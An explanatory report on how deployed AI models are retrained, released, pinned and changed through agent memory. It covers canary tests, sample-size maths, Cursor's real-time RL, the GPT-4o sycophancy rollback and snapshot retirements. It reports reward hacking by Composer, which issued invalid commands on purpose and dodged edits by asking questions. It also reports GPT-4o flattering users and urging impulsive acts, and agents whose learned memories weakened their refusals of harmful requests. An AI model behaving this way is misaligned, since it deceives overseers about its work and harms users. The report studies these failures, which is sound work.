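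The engineers retrained their models on schedules ranging from hourly to every few months, and none described a scientific method for choosing one. One engineer said that the schedule was "just like, finger to the wind". Another engineer's company started each training run, which took three to four hours, as soon as the last one finished. A third company retrained every day so that nobody had to worry about whether the model was out of date.

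Waiting for measured drift before retraining can waste updates on false alarms, as the error threshold did in Dasari's main tests. In an extreme case, a set of card transactions that Dasari also tested, the drift detector used its whole retraining allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. In that set, 190 of 428 inputs had clearly shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy, and fraud was so rare that the error rate fluctuated by chance.

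Retraining can be the wrong response even to a real alarm, because the new model may learn a fault in the data, as with the late laboratory results. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy that retrains only if a detector reports drift, enough labels have arrived, and the live model has become measurably worse. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions aren't met, the policy alerts a person and leaves the model alone.

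Engineers can train the new version from scratch or continue training from the old version's weights. According to *Continual Learning* (2023), industry writing on retraining mostly assumes training from scratch, which wastes computing. But training from scratch has a safety advantage. If engineers delete bad examples from the training data, the new version never learns from them, whereas a version trained from the old weights may retain their effects.

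The new version then has to pass checks before release. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, studied 3,000 automated training systems at Google, which produced more than 450,000 models in about four months. On average, each system updated its models seven times a day, but only one retraining in four led to a release. Some new models were no better than the live one, and some failed other checks. Google also limited the number of releases to avoid overloading its servers, so not all the unreleased models were bad.

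Many of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed keep adding to their tests. At one company, three people reviewed the failed predictions each week, and analysts then collected similar cases for the test set. This makes the same failure less likely to return. But if the test keeps changing, this month's score isn't comparable to last year's, so a company that wants to notice slow decline also needs some fixed test cases.

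### Releasing it in stages

A model that does well on stored data can still fail in use, so many companies first run a new model beside the old one. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* calls this shadow testing. Both models receive the same live inputs, and the company records the new model's answers but sends customers only the old model's. In 2025, Uber was doing this for over 75% of its critical online uses. Shadow testing reveals crashes, delays and unexpected changes in predictions at no risk to customers. It can't show how people would react to the new answers, which is a serious gap for a chatbot because a user's second message depends on the first reply.

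The next step is a small release to real users, which engineers call a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how a streaming company gives new software to a tiny random group of users, then halts the release and restores the old version if that group has more errors. Engineers want to watch the results as they come in, but with an ordinary statistical test, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Netflix uses tests that allow for constant checking. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests keep the false alarm rate within a set limit and let software stop a bad release automatically.

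If nothing breaks, the company can run an A/B comparison, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Companies usually compare the groups on a business measure, such as how many people click or cancel. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that a change goes to everyone if it makes significantly more people subscribe. A change that raised subscriptions by misleading people would also pass this test.

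The company then widens the release step by step. At LinkedIn, experiments went through an average of four steps on the way to all users, according to *SQR* (2018). Staff had chosen more than 300 different sequences of steps in 2015 alone, which suggests they were mostly guessing. In the interviews, retraining was usually automatic, but engineers checked the results before letting a model move to the next stage.

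If something goes wrong, the company rolls back to an earlier model. Uber does this automatically when errors, delays or processor use pass a limit. A model that gives bad answers quickly and without errors would stay within these limits, so Uber also monitors the predictions themselves. Several of the engineers kept an older or simpler model ready as a replacement. Others patched the live system with hand-written rules because retraining took too long. One did this when a model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president. Such rules tend to stay permanently because nobody is sure what removing them would do.

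All this checking can worsen overall results. In tests on 13 streams of data, Sadeghian and colleagues put every retrained model through a two-stage canary test. When retraining carried the same penalty as a single wrong prediction, removing the canary test improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because good updates reached users sooner. Even on a stream with deliberately corrupted data, where the policy did roll back, simply retraining did better. But the researchers penalized every wrong prediction equally, so a canary test got little credit for preventing a rare disaster, which is the main reason to have one where errors can injure people.

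### How many uses does a test need?

The size of the first release determines what it can detect. Suppose that the old version fails in 1% of uses and the new one in 1.5%. A maker that wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, can use a standard formula, which the consultancy Select Statistics gives as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

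Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n is the number of uses needed for each version. With rates of 0.01 and 0.015, n is about 7,700. The table shows n for other changes in the failure rate.

| Failure rate, old version | Failure rate, new version | Uses needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 2.35 million |

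The formula treats each use as independent, but one person's requests tend to resemble each other. A test on a few heavy users therefore needs more uses than the formula gives.

Sometimes the maker only wants to see a new kind of harm once. If the harm occurs with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the same expression to plan small medical trials. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, the maker needs about 300,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing it. Drug safety experts use a shortcut called the "rule of 3", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a harm has not appeared in n patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 300,000 uses without the harm, the maker can conclude that it is rarer than about one in 100,000, but not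 that it never happens.

If a service with a million uses a day sends 1% of its traffic to a new version, that version gets 10,000 uses a day. That is enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% within a day. If detecting a rarer harm takes 300,000 uses, the small release would need 30 days to reach that number, while a full release would need about seven hours. A small release therefore catches common failures while affecting few uses, but unless the company waits for weeks, rare harms will first appear after everyone has the new version. Somebody also has to recognise the harm, and a chatbot's bad medical advice may look like any other conversation in the logs.

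### Models that learn almost continuously

Google's search engine uses a model to estimate the chance that someone will click on an advertisement. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model trains on past searches once, in the order they happened, and continues to learn as new ones arrive. The model makes a prediction for each example before learning from it. Google compares these predictions with what people clicked on, which gives it a constantly updated measure of accuracy on unseen data without a separate test set.

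In 2025 this was still how Google trained its advertising models. Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues write in *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) that a new model first spends a couple of days catching up on many months of data, typically using 64 to 256 specialised chips. After that it needs only one to four chips to keep up with new data. Training runs in cycles of, for example, one hour, and the system saves a copy of the model after each. If a component fails, the system returns to the last copy and repeats the cycle. It also pauses a model whose numbers have grown out of control. These precautions protect against technical breakdowns, but they would not stop a model from learning from misleading clicks while training ran smoothly.

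ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, went further with a recommendation system called *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). Monolith updates the live system's weights for particular users, videos or products every minute or so, but updates the neural network that all predictions share only once a day. This probably limits the damage from bad data, since what the model learns from one person's clicks at first mostly affects predictions about that person and those items.

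In a live test on an advertising model, online training improved the AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. It is less clear that updates need to be so frequent. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation on a public dataset of ad clicks, comparing models that updated at different intervals with one that stopped learning after the first five days.

| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
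|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Hourly updates achieved about 90% of the gain from half-hourly ones, and five-hourly updates achieved about two-thirds. An hour is long enough for an automatic test, so a company could get most of the benefit and still have a release gate.

Both companies say that they learn continuously because people's interests change quickly. This is practical because feedback is fast and most errors do little harm. A click usually comes soon after the advertisement appears, although Monolith has to store some records for days until a customer decides whether to buy. Monolith saves a full copy of its training weights only once a day. Liu and colleagues calculated that if one of 1,000 servers fails every ten days, the model loses a day of feedback from about 15,000 of its 15 million daily users. They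 found that this made almost no difference to the model's quality.

A single wrong prediction in an advertising auction can lose Google very little, but a learning model can make the same error everywhere at once. In an example from Anil and colleagues, someone searches for "yarn for sale", and one shop's advertisement has a 15.3% chance of a click while another's has 10.4%. Suppose, in a simplified auction, that the first shop offers $1.00 per click and the second $1.40. Showing the first advertisement would then earn Google 15.3 cents on average, and showing the second would earn 14.6 cents. If the model wrongly puts the second shop's chance at 11.5%, Google will show the wrong advertisement and lose less than a cent. Over 100,000 such auctions, the loss would be about $740.

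Continuous learning can also fail completely. *Understanding and Mitigating Training Instability in Large-Scale Recommender Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens to Google's models for recommending short videos. A sudden change in what people watch can produce very large corrections to the weights. The weights then grow so large that the model's outputs become extreme, which causes even larger errors. The researchers limited the size of the corrections and of the signals inside the network, and reduced the influence of extreme errors. When they made the models learn five times faster than usual, the models without these protections consistently failed, while those with them finished training. An extra gate could have kept a failed model from reaching users, though it would not have prevented the failures.

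Errors in recommender systems seem minor only by the measures companies use, such as clicks. A recommender that learns to show a teenager more and more videos about extreme dieting may get more clicks, even though the videos could harm the teenager.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Besides Cursor Tab, Cursor trains a language model called Composer, which edits code and runs commands for programmers, at close to this pace. In a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains it by reinforcement learning on the reactions of real users:

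1. Programmers work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions.
2. Software converts the programmers' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights, and produces a new version.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
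5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor trains on real users' reactions because it can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. It keeps the cycle short because the rewards reflect how people reacted to a particular version of the model. If the model has changed a lot since then, the rewards are a poorer guide to what it should do next, and training is more likely to reinforce a behavior beyond the point where it helps.

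In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the company found that the model's edits survived in the programmers' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the first two depend on what programmers notice, while an edit that introduces a security hole can stay in the code unnoticed for years.

Composer also found two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns 0.2 −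 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so it scores better by issuing an invalid command and getting 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, so no single one looked wrong. But the share of replies containing an edit began to fall, and would have fallen very far if Cursor had not changed the reward. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly when it talked people out of bookings it couldn't make. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring, so some of the affected versions had probably passed the tests before release.

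Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in real use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will react badly, so each exploit becomes a bug report. This is plausible for broken commands and needless questions, which annoy people immediately, but much less convincing for faults that users can't see or don't mind. The tests don't cover everything either. When Cursor announced a later version, Composer 2.5, it wrote that existing benchmarks don't capture qualities such as communication style well, although these matter in real use.

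Programmers usually react to an edit within an hour. Cursor expects them to give Composer longer tasks and check on it only every few hours. Their feedback would then be less frequent but more informative, because they would be judging finished work.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI updated its model more slowly than Cursor and with more checks, but it still released a harmful update. The model, GPT-4o, ran ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million people were using each week. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it trained the model to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply.

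OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't test which of the changes was responsible.

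The update generally did well on OpenAI's tests with stored questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the staff's impressions and released the update.

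OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model's flattery was a problem. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. OpenAI could easily have tested 7,700 users, or a million, but it would only have measured more precisely how much they liked being flattered. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get thumbs up. A slower release might have exposed fewer people to the flattery, but only if someone had been checking for it.

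OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its other tests and A/B comparisons.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first and comment on it directly.
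- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it covers problems that no test exists for yet. It is also the hardest to keep to, because testers will often feel that a new model is slightly off, and a company that always waited for them to be satisfied would release very little.

The process did make the mistake easier to correct, because OpenAI knew when the behaviour had changed and had a fixed earlier version to return to. If ChatGPT had learned from each thumbs up as it arrived, the flattery might have grown gradually, with no obvious version to restore.

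### When does frequent retraining become online learning?

Whether a system learns online depends on more than how often it updates. About 1% of the Google systems that Xin and colleagues studied updated their models more than 100 times a day, but those with a release gate were still periodically retrained. Monolith learns online because its minute-by-minute changes take effect for users immediately.

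But a gate protects users only from harms that can be detected with the time and data available. Suppose the service with a million uses a day replaces its model every five hours. Even if everyone gets each version at once, each version gets at most about 208,000 uses. The chance that a one-in-100,000 harm appears before the next version arrives is 88%, and once that version arrives, the company may have only a saved copy of the old one to investigate. If only 1% of users get a version, it gets about 2,100 uses. The chance of seeing the harm is then 2%, and the test is too small even to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5%.

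Versions released more often also depend more on one another. Each new version of Composer is trained on how people reacted to the last one, so a bad behavior that passes the tests can affect the next version's training data. At full speed, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions a year. If it compares each version only with the one before, as the post seems to imply, small losses could add up, as in bio-creep.

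Composer therefore counts as periodically retrained for failures its tests cover, but it is close to online learning for other failures, because users will usually encounter those first. GPT-4o was also close to online learning for sycophancy, even though its major updates came months apart.

A company can update quickly and still leave time for slow tests. It could keep a small random group of users on one version for a month while everyone else receives updates, then compare that version with the one everyone else has by then. A month would be long enough to collect data from hundreds of thousands of uses, and the comparison would show the combined effect of that month's updates. Testers could also spend days with the current version once a month, as Feng and colleagues suggested experts do every couple of years for medical software.

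## How fixed is a pinned model snapshot?

A company that builds a product on another company's language model usually doesn't run the model itself. Its software sends each request to the provider, which can change the model without the customer doing anything. To give customers some control, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer snapshots, fixed versions that customers can request by name. Always requesting the same snapshot is called pinning. Pinning normally fixes the model's weights, but changes to other parts of the service can still alter the answers. A pinned snapshot is also available only until the provider retires it, often after a year or two.

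### Fixed names and moving names

Providers also offer model names that they redirect to the newest version. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the model that paying ChatGPT users currently get, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to it on November 24, 2026. Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

A moving name is convenient for trying new models but risky in a finished product, because developers tune their instructions to one version. Suppose an insurer's software uses a model to read claim letters and answer with one word, "approve" or "refer". If a new version adds a sentence of explanation, the software may fail on every letter, even if the new version judges claims better. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes how "your whole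 application that you built on top starts misbehaving". OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* strongly recommends that developers pin finished products to a snapshot and build tests to run before changing versions.

A model name that always points to the latest snapshot is easy to mistake for the name of a fixed one. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, and that customers commonly mistake the new names for aliases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot of that model, also without a date. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asked for a dated version of GPT-5 so that the model's behaviour wouldn't change after scientists had published results about it.

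### What the providers promise

The table compares the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google set for developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise for a fixed name | Performance and behaviour "remain consistent" | Weights and configuration do not change | Stable models "usually don't change" |
| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months for most models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days | Two weeks for previews |
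| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |

Google's promise is the weakest, and its wording mattered in 2026. In July, Google was advising most makers of finished products to use a specific stable model, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. On October 8, it deprecated that model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same day, it redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released only eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers who had pinned either model and missed the announcement were now using a different one under the old name.

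A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that requests will keep going to the same model. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer complained that a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had started to give worse answers. A reply confirmed that requests for it now went to the general version.

Redirection keeps a product running, which the maker of a casual app may well prefer. For a medical or financial product, it is worse than an error message, because the maker would notice an error at once, while a redirect puts a model the maker has never tested into service. Google's platform for business customers typically returns an error for a retired model.

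### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of changes between snapshots, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 98% to 2%, as Confino reported in *Over just a few months* (2023), and many people took this as proof that the model was getting worse.

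In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test used only prime numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the March version appeared far more accurate. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that OpenAI had changed GPT-4's behaviour without reducing its ability.

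Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised their figures. According to AIwire (2023), GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the revised test had equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4's June score would then fit the guessing explanation, but its March score would be too high. The researchers noticed that the March version had worked through the problem in steps, as instructed, and that the later version handled those instructions differently. This still fits a change of behaviour, since a model can keep an ability but stop using it in response to a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) likewise thought slightly different prompts would bring the ability out.

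The distinction matters less to a developer whose prompt has stopped working. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and suspected that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But he thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here", because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes without explanation.

The study compared one snapshot with another, so it can't show whether either changed after release. If anything, it supports pinning, because a developer who stayed on the March version would have avoided the change for as long as OpenAI offered that version.

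### The same weights can give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one partly by chance. A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance is involved. Developers who wanted repeatable answers used to set it to zero, so that the software always picked the most probable token. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include it now fail.

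Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still change the result.

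Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so two answers to the same prompt may then diverge completely. If such a switch had a one in 1,000 chance of happening at each token, 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one.

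Providers also change the software around the model. Anthropic lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as parts that can change while the weights stay fixed. It says these changes occasionally cause minor differences, and are the most likely cause if a pinned model starts to behave unexpectedly. Some customers may not find the differences minor. For example, if a new safety classifier began to block questions about overdoses, a pharmacy's assistant could suddenly become much less useful.

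Faults in the service can be more disruptive. *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, another thread on Google's forum, records customers whose products went offline when a stable model began to return errors. The errors described the model as no longer available, although its listed shutdown date, October 16, 2026, had not yet come. The model soon returned, and one customer guessed that Google had disabled the wrong one. Pinning offered no protection, because every request for the pinned name failed.

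These effects complicate the idea that a locked system gives the same result for the same input. Defining "locked" as giving the same output probabilities for the same input accounts for deliberate randomness, but on a shared server even those probabilities depend slightly on what other customers are sending at that moment. This influence ends with the request and leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't learning. A pinned model is therefore locked in the sense that use doesn't change it, but it gives only approximately the same result for the same input. If the provider replaces a safety classifier, the system around the model also changes, even though the model itself stays locked.

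### Checking what a provider serves

Customers can't inspect the weights on a provider's servers, so they have to judge from the answers whether a pinned model has changed. Because one odd answer proves little, they need to collect many answers to the same prompts from both the reference model and the service, then test statistically whether the same model could have produced both sets.

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin published a method of this kind, called model equality testing. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download and run for comparison. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the original weights. A provider may have compressed the weights to save memory, for example, or have a bug in its software, so the result doesn't prove that those providers were cheating.

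Customers of a closed model have no copy of the original to run, so they have to save a set of its answers when they first pin it. Suppose the insurer's model answered "approve" to a borderline letter 70% of the time at first and now does so 60% of the time. By the formula for comparing two failure rates in a staged rollout, the insurer needs about 350 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If only one request in ten goes to the altered model, the overall rate falls to 69%, and the insurer needs about 33,000 answers from each period. An intermittent fault could therefore affect many customers before any of them could prove it.

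*Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026) describes a developer who used the model to classify short audio clips, 33 at a time, with the temperature at zero and settings unchanged since April. When the answers became less consistent, the developer asked Google whether it had swapped the model and whether any model name always refers to the same version. The cause could have been a new model, different serving software or an unlucky run of clips, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

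### When the snapshot ends

Providers retire old models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic retired the September 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, after 14 months. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months.

Pinning therefore delays changes, which then arrive together. Anthropic recommends replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5.5, and it released Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in between. A customer who moved at each release had to test three times, but each change was smaller and the customer chose when to make it. A customer who stayed on Sonnet 4.5 had to take all the changes at once, by Anthropic's deadline, and could not return to the old version if something went wrong afterwards.

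The notice period can be too short for a careful test. Anthropic guarantees only 60 days' notice. Even if a small company with 100 uses a day ran both models on every request, it would take 77 days to reach the 7,700 uses needed to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5%. Stored test cases would speed up the test if the company has enough of them and they resemble its current work.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but on October 14, 2026, it announced that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cited neither in the announcement. OpenAI uses one of these snapshots, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, as the example in its own guide where it advises developers to pin.

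Once a snapshot is retired, outsiders also can't reproduce a harmful answer, even if they know exactly which version gave it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying, and has committed to preserving the weights for the long term. It hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point. A company that can't accept these limits can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where it controls the surrounding software and the retirement date.

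People who use a chatbot directly have even less control. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users protested, including some who thought of the model as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Developers who had pinned GPT-4o weren't affected, and they can still use two dated snapshots until January 2027.

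OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement and advises developers to compare the two models' outputs, speed and cost on typical requests. This comparison should show an insurer whether claim letters still get the right label. It would be much less help to the people who protested in 2025, because they missed GPT-4o's personality.

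## What still changes in a language-model agent with frozen weights?

Pinning a snapshot fixes a model's weights, but a language-model agent also includes a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools based on its output, and often saves notes for later sessions. If the notes change, the agent can behave differently even though its model is locked. In one experiment, notes from ordinary programming work cut an agent's refusals of harmful requests by almost half.

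An agent can be adaptive even when its model is locked. Suppose the insurer from the last section turns its model into an agent that keeps notes on past claims. On Monday the agent refers a borderline letter from a garage to a member of staff. During the week, staff approve several of the garage's claims, and the agent notes that claims from this garage are usually sound. On Friday it approves an identical letter. The model would still produce the same probabilities if given exactly the same text, but the text now includes the note.

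### The parts that can change

Lasting changes to an agent can occur in its weights, its context (the text the model is working from), its memory, its tools, and the program around the model.

| Part | Example | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cursor's Composer, which the company retrains every few hours | Until later training overwrites it |
| Context | A long session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Usually until the session ends |
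| Memory | CLAUDE.md, a file of notes and instructions that Claude Code reads when a session starts | Until someone edits the file |
| Surrounding program | SICA, a research agent that rewrites its own code | Until the next rewrite |
| Tools | Alita, a research agent that writes small programs and saves them for reuse | Until someone removes the tool |

Everything below the first row can change while the model stays locked, and the effects can be large. SICA raised its score on a software repair test from 17% to 53% by editing its own code.

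Context is the borderline case of learning in deployment. A correction that disappears when a session ends hardly counts, but one that lasts through a months-long session could matter as much as a permanent note. Memory also works through the context, since a note has no effect until the agent retrieves it into context. A bad note can therefore go unused for a long time and then affect the one task it seems relevant to.

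A method called Cartridges compresses documents into lists of numbers that a model can use directly. An agent could store its experiences the same way instead of as text. Its weights would stay frozen, but nobody could read its memory.

### Soar and ACT-R

Language models don't learn in use unless someone builds that in, but some older AI systems were designed to learn whenever they run. Among them are Soar and ACT-R, the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, which are fixed programs meant to supply the general machinery of a mind. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987) wrote in *Varieties of Learning in Soar* that Soar "integrates learning into all of its problem-solving behavior".

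A Soar agent stores its skills as if-then rules. Some rules propose actions, others compare the proposals, and a fixed procedure picks one (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). If the rules can't settle the choice, the agent reaches an impasse. Soar then treats resolving the impasse as a smaller problem and works on it in the same way.

The agent learns from the impasse through chunking. Suppose a robot has to build a tower with a red block on top of a blue one, and its rules propose moving either block first. No rule ranks one move above the other, so the robot imagines both. If it stacks the red block too early, it will have to take it off again to move the blue block into place, so it decides to move the blue block first. Soar traces which facts led to that decision and saves a new rule, called a chunk: if one block belongs under another and isn't yet in place,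 move the lower one first. The rule leaves out facts that the reasoning didn't use, such as the colour of the table. The next time the robot faces a similar choice, the rule applies at once and there is no impasse.

The robot also skips the reasoning the next time. If the original reasoning was wrong, it will repeat the mistake quickly and without reconsidering it.

ACT-R chooses among its rules using numbers called utilities, which reflect how well each rule has worked before. Nason and Laird added a similar mechanism to Soar, so that an agent could record how well its actions had worked and use that record when choosing.

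A Soar agent resembles a language-model agent with frozen weights because its underlying program stays fixed while the knowledge it works with grows. But a language model stays the same by default, whereas a Soar agent's developer has to limit or switch off its learning to keep it the same.

The best-known Soar system in military use is TacAir-Soar, which flies simulated aircraft in training exercises. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour exercise in 1997. It is unclear whether that version ran with chunking switched off. A version from about 1995 used a form of chunking to remember the events of a mission, so that the simulated pilot could explain its decisions afterwards. Its tactics came instead from about 1,700 rules, which the developers based on military doctrine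 and experts' knowledge. They hoped to add learning from human pilots' comments later.

The task gave them good reasons to limit learning. The simulated pilots were supposed to follow doctrine and behave like people, even if that meant losing, and a pilot that learned to win by exploiting quirks of the simulator would have been useless for training. Organisers also wanted to repeat scenarios, which is harder if the opponents have changed since the last run. Learning could also slow the agent down, because some learned rules take a long time to compare with the current situation. Researchers found a way to prevent this slowdown, but it restricted what the rules could express.

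### Experience that weakens refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from their own work, a change the paper calls "misevolution". Most of the tests left the weights unchanged and some retrained them, and safety declined in both kinds.

In one of these tests, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, spent three rounds fixing bugs in real software and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write several kinds of harmful software, with and without those strategies in its context. In another test, a program spent 20 rounds searching for the arrangement of model calls that best solved programming problems. This test used Qwen2.5-72B, which refused far fewer harmful requests even before the search. The table shows the results, including the effect of adding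 a short instruction meant to limit the damage.

| | Before learning | After learning | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Program: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Program: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory test, the instruction was for the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, and the partial recovery fits that explanation. But the test compared an agent with no memory to one with a set of coding strategies, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from what the agent had learned and how much any long piece of coding advice placed before the request would have caused.

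The search settled on a simple program in which the model answers three times and a final step combines the answers or chooses between them. The final step tended to favor the more detailed answer, which was often the more dangerous one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step used any answer that wasn't one, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did. This would happen 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request usually resemble each other, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it shows how a program can weaken a model's refusals without changing the model.

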